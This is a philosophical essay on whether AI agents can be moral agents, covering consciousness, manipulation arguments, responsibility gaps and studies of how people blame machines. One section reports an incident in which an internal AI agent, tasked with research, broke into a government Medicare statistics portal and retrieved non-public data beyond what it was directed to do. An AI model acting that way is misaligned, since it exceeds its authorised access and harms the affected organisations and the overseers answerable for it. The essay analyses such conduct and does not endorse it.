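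If an agent passes all these tests as well as any person does, anyone who still denies that it grasps moral reasons must have in mind something that makes no difference to what it does. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, suggests this might be an understanding of the full weight of moral facts, which she thinks a computer couldn't have even if it one day "knew" the facts. She argues that we know torture is wrong because we have been in pain ourselves.

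### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Philosophers call a being *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be that being. They sometimes imagine a zombie, which is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but feels nothing. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent. If you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, it will step off. But it has never been in pain, so she doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. In her view, nothing can matter to a being without feelings, and its "values" are just items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Himma also thinks that moral agency presupposes consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have feelings like pride and shame.

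Semler replies that a zombie could know a great deal about pain, including that people want it to stop and how it affects what they do. People often have to rely on such knowledge too. None of us knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Our own feelings can also mislead us, since someone who has sometimes been sad may wrongly think she knows what depression is like.

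Véliz thinks we can sympathise with kinds of pain we have never felt, such as labour pain, as long as we have some idea of what pain is like. The people in Semler's examples all do. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her argument is partly speculative. But she asks why knowing a lot about pain is not enough, and why having felt a little of it should help someone understand the rest of morality. For example, it isn't obvious that having had a headache helps anyone understand what is wrong with breaking a promise.

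Véliz and Semler both discuss psychopaths, who can be intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong but show little remorse or sympathy. Véliz takes this as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions doesn't make someone a moral agent. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may have trouble governing themselves for other reasons. Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so studying them can't tell us much about a being that feels nothing.

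I find Véliz more convincing about caring than about knowledge. When we blame the administrator for a careless installation, we often mean that she knew enough about the risk to her patients but didn't care enough. Semler answers that a being without feelings could still want others to be well off, because a desire is defined by what it leads someone to do. On that view, an agent might care about patients if it looked for security holes without being told to and gave up other goals to fix them. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives some reason to doubt that current models have such desires, since offering them a prize they preferred didn't improve their work. But the experiment doesn't show that caring requires feelings, because a zombie's preferences could affect its behavior in all the ways ours affect our own.

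A zombie that had hurt someone could also admit what it did, explain why that was wrong and offer compensation, but it couldn't feel guilty. If blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel something, blaming a zombie would be pointless. Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who think emotions are central to responsibility.

### Companies and the people in them

If a moral agent has to have feelings, it is hard to explain why we hold companies responsible. We may think a company owes people an apology for polluting their river, although the company presumably feels nothing. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, arguing that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They don't require the group to have feelings of its own.

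A company's decision can differ from what its members decided, so "the company decided" isn't always shorthand for their decisions. Suppose the clinic has three directors, who agree that it should buy a new record system only if the system is both secure and affordable.

| | Is it secure? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
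| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and acts on the results, the clinic buys the system even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. So we can't always explain what the clinic does by assuming that it shares the majority's view.

Semler mentions the natural reply that a company's members are conscious even if the company is not, and that their consciousness may be necessary for it to be a moral agent at all. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic to say that her employer has seen her records. The person who opens the letter winces, and the clinic may change what it does as a result. An AI agent has no members who could react this way.

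This reply weakens the comparison between companies and machines, but anyone who gives it also concedes that a moral agent need not have the feelings itself. The clinic's AI agent works among people who have feelings and could also read the letter. That gives us some reason to hold the clinic responsible, with the agent as part of it, but not to hold the agent responsible by itself. A better test would be a company whose directors and staff were all AI agents. If they could understand and judge the company's options, the company might meet List and Pettit's conditions. Anyone who blames ordinary companies but wouldn't blame this one must think that human feelings make the difference. Semler's own argument doesn't depend on companies, and she thinks that something could be a moral agent without containing any consciousness.

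### Which practices would make sense?

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop arguing about what moral agency requires and ask instead how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume a responsible agent, and which of these practices would be justified. Stahl describes a related argument that we need to ascribe responsibility to computers as a practical solution, because we can't trace everything machines do back to humans.

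After the leak, the clinic could take away the agent's permission to install software. This makes sense if the agent is likely to repeat its mistake, whether or not it understands or feels anything. The clinic could also ask the agent to explain what it did, which is useful only if its explanations are reliable. It could demand compensation for the patients, but then the agent would need money or insurance. Punishment is the hardest to justify. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because the robot wouldn't value its freedom.

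Véliz finds it unsatisfying to stop asking whether machines are really moral agents. She says we ask for practical reasons, because if machines aren't moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. She also worries that people who build and run algorithms will escape blame if we blame the algorithms. That is a good reason to keep investigating those people, but blaming an algorithm needn't excuse them. If two nurses each skip a safety check and a patient dies, one nurse's fault doesn't remove the other's.

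Some practices also depend on the answers that Behdadi and Munthe want to do without. Alrawashdeh points out that victims can find it empowering to tell the person who harmed them, "you have wronged me". The patient whose employer saw her records may want to say this. If she says it to the clinic's agent, the agent may well produce an apology, but whether she should accept it depends on whether the agent understood what it had done to her, and perhaps on whether it could feel sorry.

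## Is a choice the machine's own if its makers shaped it?

The patient whose employer saw her records might not want to say anything to the clinic's agent. She might think that it only did what its makers built it to do, and that her complaint is against them. People take the same view of thermostats. The engineer worked out that a cold room needs heat and designed the metal strip accordingly. The user decided how warm the room should be by turning the dial to 20. If turning on the heating was a decision at all, the engineer and the user seem to have made it between them.

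This works for a thermostat because it faces so few situations that the engineer could think through all of them in advance, leaving only the target temperature for the user to set. The makers of more capable machines may supply the aim without working out how to achieve it.

### Moves that nobody else worked out

Arthur Samuel's checkers program compared its possible moves without help from any person, so if anyone chose its moves, the program did. Samuel might have preferred a different move, and it would be strange to call a move his choice when he would have chosen another. The aim of winning still came from him, however.

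Even some of a trained model's aims may not come from its makers. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid real estate work, though nobody seems to have asked them to. On Dretske's account, a connection formed by learning can give a system reasons of its own. But a preference that the makers didn't intend isn't automatically the model's own, just as a dent that a car gets at the factory is neither part of the design nor the car's doing.

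### The machine as a manipulated person

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in people. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends, whose professor wants her to do nothing but study. When he can't persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised that she would now rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs both options and stays at home. Nobody forced her, and she did what she wanted, but it seems wrong to hold her responsible because somebody else gave her that desire.

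Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that every machine is in much the same position as Beth, because its makers determined whatever states it has that work like beliefs and desires. He grants that a machine could have such states, rank its options, and represent what counts as harm. He doesn't base his objection on machines' lack of consciousness.

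He distinguishes this from limiting someone's options. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that anything his colleague does will hurt a certain woman. The colleague can still choose between spreading lies about her and emptying her bank account, and if he does what he genuinely wanted to do, he is responsible. If the man instead alters his colleague's mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything but hurt her, the colleague isn't responsible, even though he has as many options as before. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of influence "covert nonconstraining control" when the manipulator instils the beliefs and desires that lead the victim to do what the manipulator wants.

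According to Courtenage, a design has to work this way because people build a machine to achieve some goal and want to be sure that it will. He doesn't think a random element would help. A person who rolls a die to make a decision has chosen to use the die, but a machine uses one because it was designed to. Nor could a machine free itself by rewriting its own code, since it would evaluate each change by standards that came from the original design.

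Founders set a company's goals too, but Courtenage makes an exception for companies because they are made up partly of people. A board can give a company new environmental goals because its members care about the environment, whatever the founders wanted. A machine has users and supervisors, but they aren't parts of it. By this reasoning, a company whose directors and staff were all AI agents would have an excuse for everything it did.

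Courtenage also allows that a general enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose only built-in goal is to make people happy by being happy itself. Its makers give it a general definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from happy people. He doesn't say how general a design has to be. The clinic's agent seems closer to this robot than to a thermostat, since its developers may never have heard of Birch or Cedar. But they may also have trained it in detail on how to weigh cost against security, which would have influenced its choice even if neither system came up in training.

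### The same argument applied to people

Philosophers originally used cases like Beth's to argue about human beings. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, summarise a well-known series by Derk Pereboom, in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill her.
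2. His manipulators programmed him in advance to reason this way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Nobody manipulated him, but he lives in a deterministic world in which ordinary causes gave him the same tendencies.

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. If Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the fourth, and neither is anybody else in a deterministic world.

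Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She uses her knowledge of the state of the world and its laws to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie could be exactly like a man whose parents conceived him in the usual way.

Anyone who uses this argument to excuse machines has to explain why it doesn't excuse people too. Evolution gave the administrator her appetites and fears, and her parents and teachers gave her much of her conscience. She can reconsider her values only by relying on other values she already has, and Courtenage finds the same problem in a machine that rewrites its code.

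The philosopher Michael McKenna runs the argument in the other direction. He starts with the fourth case, where he thinks an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If the cases are alike, we should be equally undecided about the first. McKenna also points to real people whose values change suddenly without their control, as some new parents and religious converts report. Harry Frankfurt goes further and holds that it doesn't matter how a person came to be the way she is. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) similarly argues that a language model's values can be authentic even though people encoded them, as long as the model can reason about them and act on them coherently.

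Another of Mele's cases makes this hard to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing and worked to become that way. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values, so she makes a plan and kills him. She reasons as coherently as Chuck does, yet many people would blame Chuck and not her.

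John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he argues that the intentions of whoever created Ernie don't affect whether Ernie is responsible decades later. But he doesn't think Plum is responsible when neuroscientists press the button. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer's account with Ravizza requires the process behind a decision to be the agent's own, and Fischer thinks the process in this case isn't Plum's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adopts the same requirement for AI systems.

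On this view, it matters when the makers shape the machine. Developers who train a model from scratch are more like Diana, because they aren't replacing an earlier agent's values. If they later secretly retrain the clinic's agent to favour their own products, they are more like Sally's psychologists. But it isn't obvious whether the retrained agent is the same agent with new values or a new agent on the same server. Some philosophers have a similar worry about Sally, although she keeps her memories.

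### Does it matter that somebody meant it?

One difference between a design and a childhood is that a designer intends the result, but that intention may not affect responsibility. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss Sally, a kind woman who kills her neighbour after psychologists manipulate her. They compare her with Natalie, who is just as kind until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in much the same way. If Sally isn't responsible for the killing, it is hard to see why Natalie would be. They also imagine that the psychologists had the wrong address and meant to manipulate somebody else, which doesn't seem to make Sally any more responsible.

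If the makers' intention decided whether a trait was the machine's own, the results would also be odd. Suppose developers train a model to be honest and accidentally make it spiteful. The spite would be the model's own, because nobody intended it, but the honesty would belong to the developers. We could then blame the model for insulting a patient but not praise it for telling her the truth.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested what affects people's judgments. In one of their stories, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants rated how far the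 second person in each story caused the death, acted freely, and deserved blame. The ratings below average these judgments on a scale from 1 to 7, for versions in which the second person meant to kill:

| Experiment | What set the second person off | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | Something non-human, such as the pigeon | 5.74 |
| First | Someone who planned the death and implanted the desire to kill | 3.52 |
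| Seventh | Someone who planned the death and changed the surroundings | 5.42 |
| Seventh | Someone who planned the death and implanted the desire to kill | 3.63 |

In the seventh experiment, the manipulator intended the death in both versions, but the rating fell by almost two points when the manipulator bypassed the second person's thinking. In other experiments, it made no significant difference whether the first party was human or whether it foresaw what the second would do. These are opinions about strange stories, so they can't prove who is responsible, but they suggest that people care more about how someone influences a person than about whether they meant to.

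The manipulators' precision doesn't seem to settle the matter either. If the psychologists intended Sally to kill one neighbour and she killed another, their poor aim would not make her more responsible. Mele also describes Carl, who has sworn off snacks. A manipulator gives him a resistible urge to eat one about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. The manipulator knows exactly what to aim for, but Carl seems about as responsible as he would be for giving in to an ordinary urge. He still has other values that he can use to resist it, whereas Sally has lost the values that would have stopped her.

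A developer might also run an exact copy of the clinic's agent on the same documents and learn in advance that the agent will install Birch. Running the copy would not change the agent.

Perhaps a machine's choices aren't its own because its makers can correct it when it strays. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe compares a prisoner whose jailer raises him in a dark room to be docile with someone who grows up in similar conditions by bad luck. Fewer lives are open to the prisoner, because the jailer would step in if he started to rebel. Developers who monitor a model and retrain it when it misbehaves are rather like this jailer. But if Sally's psychologists had died as soon as they finished, she would be no more responsible for the killing. Similarly, an agent's choices wouldn't become its own just because its developer went bankrupt.

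Many philosophers instead ask whether the influence bypassed a person's ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. Sally's psychologists gave her no chance to do so, whereas a child of selfish parents can meet people who object to how he behaves and come to see their point. This test doesn't help with Ernie, because he had no such ability for Diana to bypass. A model trained from scratch is like Ernie in this respect.

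For machines, it may be more useful to ask whether, after training, an agent can recognise a good argument against a value its makers gave it, and then act differently. It would also have to resist bad arguments. An agent that gives up its concern for patients whenever a user insists would have no better claim to its values than one that can never change them. An agent that passed would still have started from values it didn't choose, but the administrator did too.

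### Who answers for the harm?

Even if the agent's choices are its own, its developer is badly placed to blame it. The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. It would be outrageous for this God to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but others reply that God is too involved in the murder to blame Ernie, which leaves everyone else free to do so. On that view, the patient might be able to blame the clinic's agent even if the people who trained it could not.

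If the agent isn't responsible, though, it may be hard to find anyone who is. Courtenage leaves this question aside. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there is a growing "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, he argued that the less people can control what complex machines do, the less we can reasonably hold those people responsible. The administrator didn't pick Birch, and the developers could not have predicted the agent's choice. Each can say that we should blame people only for what they could control and foresee.

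Matthias worries that there could be harm with no human fault behind it. This differs from the older problem of "many hands", in which many people share the fault. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all contributed, so investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

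Sven Nyholm sees self-driving cars and military robots as collaborating with people rather than acting alone. Those people set the machines' goals, supervise them and can stop or change them, so he thinks we should look for responsibility among the people. A machine can then have some agency without taking any responsibility away from its supervisors. Similarly, a head surgeon may have to answer for a trainee's mistake even if she didn't choose the cut, because she decided what to let the trainee do. His argument is less convincing when nobody is really supervising, such as when an agent works through the night and its owner reads only a summary.

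Others, including the philosopher Daniel Tigard, deny that there is a gap. One reason to agree is that a person who can't predict exactly what a machine will do can still foresee that it might do harm. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, which copied itself much faster than he expected. People could reasonably debate whether he had been negligent when worms were new, but today we wouldn't accept his surprise as an excuse. So any gap for a particular kind of accident should shrink once people know that it can happen, though new kinds of machine may create new gaps.

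### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

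On 6 October, a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He began by apologizing, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". The committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, and that the company said it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. The government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian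 law.

The reported questions were about what the company had done and would do next. Nobody had directed the agent, but Kwon didn't use that as a reason for the company not to answer. He said the company now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. The company controlled both its monitoring and its notifications, as well as the delay in telling the government, so in practice it was answerable for much of what went wrong.

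None of this settles who was to blame for the break-in itself. The company may have been careless in giving the agent so much freedom, or it may have taken reasonable care and apologised anyway, as a dog's owner might apologise when the dog ruins a neighbour's furniture. To find out whether the agent chose to break in, engineers would have to test whether it had compared breaking in with stopping or asking for help, and whether a good reason not to break in would have changed what it did.

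## When do people say that a machine chose, and when do they blame it?

Engineers might be able to find out whether OpenAI's agent compared breaking in with stopping, but most people who hear about the incident will have to judge it by what the machine did and how somebody described it. Psychologists were studying judgments like these long before there were AI agents, and the best-known early experiment didn't involve a machine.

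For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a short film, made by shifting cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man and "apparently does not want to be with the first man", and the men fight.

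Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and one woman thought it broke the house because it "decided that it wasn't a strong enough trap to capture anybody". A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw parents arguing over a child. So the stories depended heavily on how the shapes moved. For example, the small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they often moved together.

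The women presumably knew that cardboard doesn't want anything. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The experiment shows how readily movement leads people to talk about wants and decisions, but it doesn't show that they believe what they say.

### Planning and feeling

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, several adults, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental ability or one personal judgment. Someone who took the survey on pain, for example, went through all 78 pairs of characters and rated which was more capable of feeling it. People completed 2,399 surveys online.

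The ratings for 18 abilities fell into two groups. A character that people thought capable of hunger usually also got high ratings for fear, pain and pleasure, and Gray and colleagues called these abilities *experience*. The other group, *agency*, included self-control, memory, planning, and telling right from wrong. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. Theriault and Young (2014), describing these findings, write that people may likewise see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

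Gray and colleagues then correlated the two scales with people's answers to some moral questions. A correlation of 1 would mean the answers rose exactly in step with a scale, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| Question about each pair of characters | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| If both had caused a death, which would deserve punishment more? | 0.82 | 0.22 |
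| Which would it be more painful for you to harm? | 0.26 | 0.85 |

Blame therefore correlated mainly with agency, and concern about harm correlated with experience. This matches the distinction between moral agents and moral patients, but it is limited evidence about machines. With 13 characters, the correlation between blame and agency depends heavily on differences like the one between a frog and an adult human. The punishment question also required only a comparison, so a person could rank Kismet above the frog and still think that neither deserved punishment. Finally, "agency" here includes knowing right from wrong, and a chess program lacks that knowledge however well it plans.

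The description of Kismet may also have helped its ratings. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* describes Kismet as a "sociable" robot that perceives social signals and delivers "his own signals" back. Respondents would probably have rated a thermostat differently.

People make a similar distinction when they consider a robot by itself. Scientific American describes a study in which a researcher named Huebner told people about a robot that acted exactly like a human. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted.

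### Robots that feel, and robots that only seem to

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, tested whether feeling affects judgments of freedom. In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or robots that looked and acted just like humans. One character, Ryan, stands in a shop for a minute holding two boxes of cereal, then puts one back. The students credited the robots with less free will and less moral responsibility than the humans, although their behaviour was the same. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had given them everything they needed to know. This had no detectable effect on any of the ratings, though on Dretske's view it matters a great deal to whether the robots had reasons of their own.

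In the second study, 278 students read that the robots either really felt pain and emotions or only appeared to. Those who read about feeling robots credited them with more free will, but the difference only just met the usual statistical standard (*p* = 0.05). They didn't hold these robots detectably more responsible. The effect on free will disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far students thought the robots had emotions, such as fear, guilt, and caring about what happened to them. How far students thought the robots had sensations, such as hearing music, didn't help to explain the effect.

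Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think an agent is free only if things can matter to it. Their results fit that, but the students rated the robots' emotions and free will in the same questionnaire. Some may have decided first that the robots were free and then assumed that free beings must care about things.

The result on responsibility is also uncertain. Joshua Shepherd had earlier asked people about Sal, a robot that finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to hold Sal responsible only if they had read that he was conscious. The second study by Nahmias and colleagues didn't describe a particular act, and it may be easier to blame a robot for stealing a wallet than to say whether robots in general deserve blame.

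*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like they judge humans when they see the machines as having more agency, but not when they see them as having more experience. This finding, like Gray and colleagues' result on punishment, is harder to fit with the idea that feeling matters most. Perhaps people think about feelings when asked whether a robot is free, and about planning and self-control when asked whom to punish. If so, Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel has some support in how people ordinarily think about freedom and less in how they think about blame.

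Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked about freedom more directly. Participants read about John sitting in a driverless car. In one version he isn't touching the steering wheel, and they answered yes or no to "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" In the other he is touching it, and they were asked whether John acted freely. Astobiza reports that people attributed free will to John more consistently than to the car. List cites the survey as suggesting that the public doesn't think AI systems have free will, but only 25 people took part, all from a Spanish population. They also learned almost nothing about what the car did, so it is hard to know what they thought it would need to do to act freely.

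### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz have used a dilemma in which someone can sacrifice one person to save four, or do nothing and let the four die. Their paper *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* describes three studies in which people blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports two further experiments in which Japanese and American participants judged robots similarly.

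This may be because people expect a robot to decide by the number of lives saved and don't expect it to be reluctant to kill. They might forgive a man who couldn't bring himself to kill, but think that a robot that did nothing had failed at its job.

People who blame the robot for not acting seem to think it could have acted. But they don't necessarily think it weighed acting against not acting, just as a woman who blames her alarm clock for letting her oversleep doesn't think the clock considered whether to ring.

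The pattern doesn't hold in every experiment. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports one that used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and in the second, it can stop the trolley by pushing someone off a footbridge. People blamed an AI more than a human for diverting the trolley, which we wouldn't expect from Malle's results, and blamed the two about equally for the push. Average ratings of how wrong the actions were didn't depend on whether the agent was human.

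Small differences in wording may explain some of these disagreements. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* describes seven experiments with short stories about a robot or a human. When the stories used words for mental states, people held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those words and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Because the researchers made both changes, it's hard to tell how much the words for mental states mattered by themselves.

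This is a problem for anyone writing about the clinic's agent. "The agent ignored the warning" and "the agent's output did not change after the warning" could describe the same event, but the first suggests that the agent noticed the warning and didn't care. A reader who blames the agent may be responding sensibly to an implication the writer had no evidence for.

### Have language models changed people's minds?

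The clearest sign of a change concerns sentience, the capacity to feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of Americans that drew 3,500 responses over one round in 2021 and two in 2023. According to the Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, people credited AI systems with significantly more of a mind in 2023 than in 2021. The release of ChatGPT between the first two rounds may partly explain the increase. By 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. But someone can think that a chatbot has feelings without thinking that it makes free choices, or the other way round.

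The evidence on blame is less clear. Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies comparing how people respond to artificial agents and to other people in matching situations. Overall, people attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents. But Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. So if the clinic's agent skipped a required security check, people might blame it about as much as they would blame the administrator for skipping one.

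Meier and colleagues studied machines that people see as acting autonomously, while Zhou's review covers a much wider range of responses and situations. Because of this difference, the two results do not show a trend towards blaming machines as we blame people. To find a trend, researchers would need to repeat the same question about blame over several years, as the sentience survey did with questions about minds.

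*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents, and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context can both contribute. But a direct measure of this perception has existed only for a short time, and few studies have used it, so reviewers have to rely on indirect signs such as blame. If we count blame as a sign that people see a machine as a moral agent, we can't also use it to test whether seeing a machine that way leads people to blame it.

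People seem to divide blame as if there were a fixed amount of it. In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw an AI as having a human-like mind blamed it more for moral wrongs and blamed the humans involved less. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* quotes Joo's concern that AI could become a "moral scapegoat". These findings make Véliz's worry about people escaping blame more pressing, since a company might face less anger over a leak if its agent has a name and a friendly manner.

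### Could most people be wrong?

Heider and Simmel said they wanted to know how their viewers' responses depended on what was on the screen, not whether the responses were correct. Later experiments similarly show which cues lead people to use words like "free" and "blame", which is useful to anyone who designs a robot or has to persuade a jury.

Surveys of how people describe a machine can't show that the descriptions are true. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that people can disagree greatly about whether the same being has a mind, and that their judgments can even contradict biological evidence. A survey of people who had seen only a machine's moves would also miss the distinction McCarthy cared about most, between searching for an answer and looking it up.

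Nahmias and colleagues still think ordinary judgments deserve some weight. In their view, a philosopher who denies that free will requires consciousness should explain why most people think it does, and why they are mistaken. Such an explanation is easy to give for the cardboard triangles, because we know who moved them, but much harder for an AI agent whose workings nobody fully understands.

Other philosophers think responsibility depends at least partly on our practices. Peter Strawson argued in 1962 that it is grounded in attitudes like resentment, gratitude and guilt, which we feel in response to people's good or ill will. To be responsible is to be a fitting target of these attitudes. Money works in roughly the same way, since a banknote is money because people treat it as money, and they couldn't all discover that they had been wrong about this. On a strong version of this view, if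 people came to resent AI agents, demand apologies from them and sometimes forgive them, the agents would be responsible partly because people treated them that way.

But Strawson's view allows for mistakes, because the attitudes have to be fitting. If a man treads on your foot, you may resent it until you learn that somebody pushed him. Our practice of blaming people includes finding out such things and changing our minds. A student who reads one paragraph about a robot and circles a number from 1 to 7 hasn't had that chance. If the clinic's patients blamed its agent for picking Birch, and then learned that it would have installed whatever came first on the list, many might stop blaming it. Researchers could test this by telling people what happened when engineers edited the agent's notes before asking them whom they blame.

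## At what point does a system become a moral decision-maker?

Suppose engineers test whether the clinic's agent responds to moral reasons, and get a mixed result. The agent switches to Cedar when it learns that Birch's maker sells patient data. But it still installs Birch when only Cedar would keep the alarm in the maternity ward working, and it disregards privacy if a user insists long enough. It does some of what we expect of a moral agent, and we have to decide whether that is enough to count it as one.

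One answer is that a sharp line separates moral agents from everything else, so the clinic's agent must be on one side or the other. Another is that there is only a scale, with the thermostat near the bottom and the administrator near the top, and no point at which moral agency begins. Dennett said much the same about belief. A third is that moral agency is a matter of degree, but people can still draw a line for a particular purpose, as the law does when it sets a minimum driving age.

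The line between moral agents and everything else is blurred, since people become moral agents by growing up and nobody can name the day it happens. The two sides still differ, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when night becomes day. The clinic's agent may be in the blurred part.

### Points inside a circle

Rawls (1999) faced a similar difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* when explaining why we owe all people equal justice even though their abilities differ so much. He answered that some all-or-nothing properties, which he called *range properties*, depend on things that vary by degree. His example was being inside a circle.

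Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a graph. A point (*x*, *y*) is inside it if

*x*² + *y*² < 1

A point's distance from the centre of the unit circle varies continuously, but being inside the circle is not a matter of degree. The squared coordinates of (0.1, 0.2) add up to 0.05, and those of (0.6, 0.7) add up to 0.85. The second point is much nearer the edge, but both are equally inside. For (0.8, 0.7) the sum is 1.13, which puts the point outside.

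Rawls thought that being a "moral person" takes a capacity to form a conception of one's own good and a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. Everyone who has both capacities to a certain minimum degree has the same basic liberties. A woman with an exceptional sense of justice may make a better judge than her neighbour, but she has no greater right to speak freely.

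Rawls was asking to whom we owe justice, so he counted people who have only the potential for these capacities, including infants. Potential isn't enough for blame. The six-month-old who breaks her father's glasses will probably know better one day, but that is no reason to blame her now. Blame also comes in degrees. We might treat being answerable at all as a range property and still blame an exhausted administrator less than a rested one for the same mistake.

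The circle doesn't explain why its edge should be in one place rather than another. *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (Andersson, 2022) collects complaints that Rawls never explained this properly. Thomas Christiano finds it ad hoc for a status to appear at a threshold and stay the same however far above it someone is. Richard Arneson says Rawls gave no plausible reason to ignore differences above the threshold. If the status depends on a capacity, a greater capacity should presumably count for more.

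Andersson replies that Rawls's principles are meant to set fair terms for people who cooperate with one another, so the relevant minimum is whatever someone needs to take part. Similarly, traffic rules require drivers to be able to stop at a red light but don't give extra right of way to those with faster reflexes.

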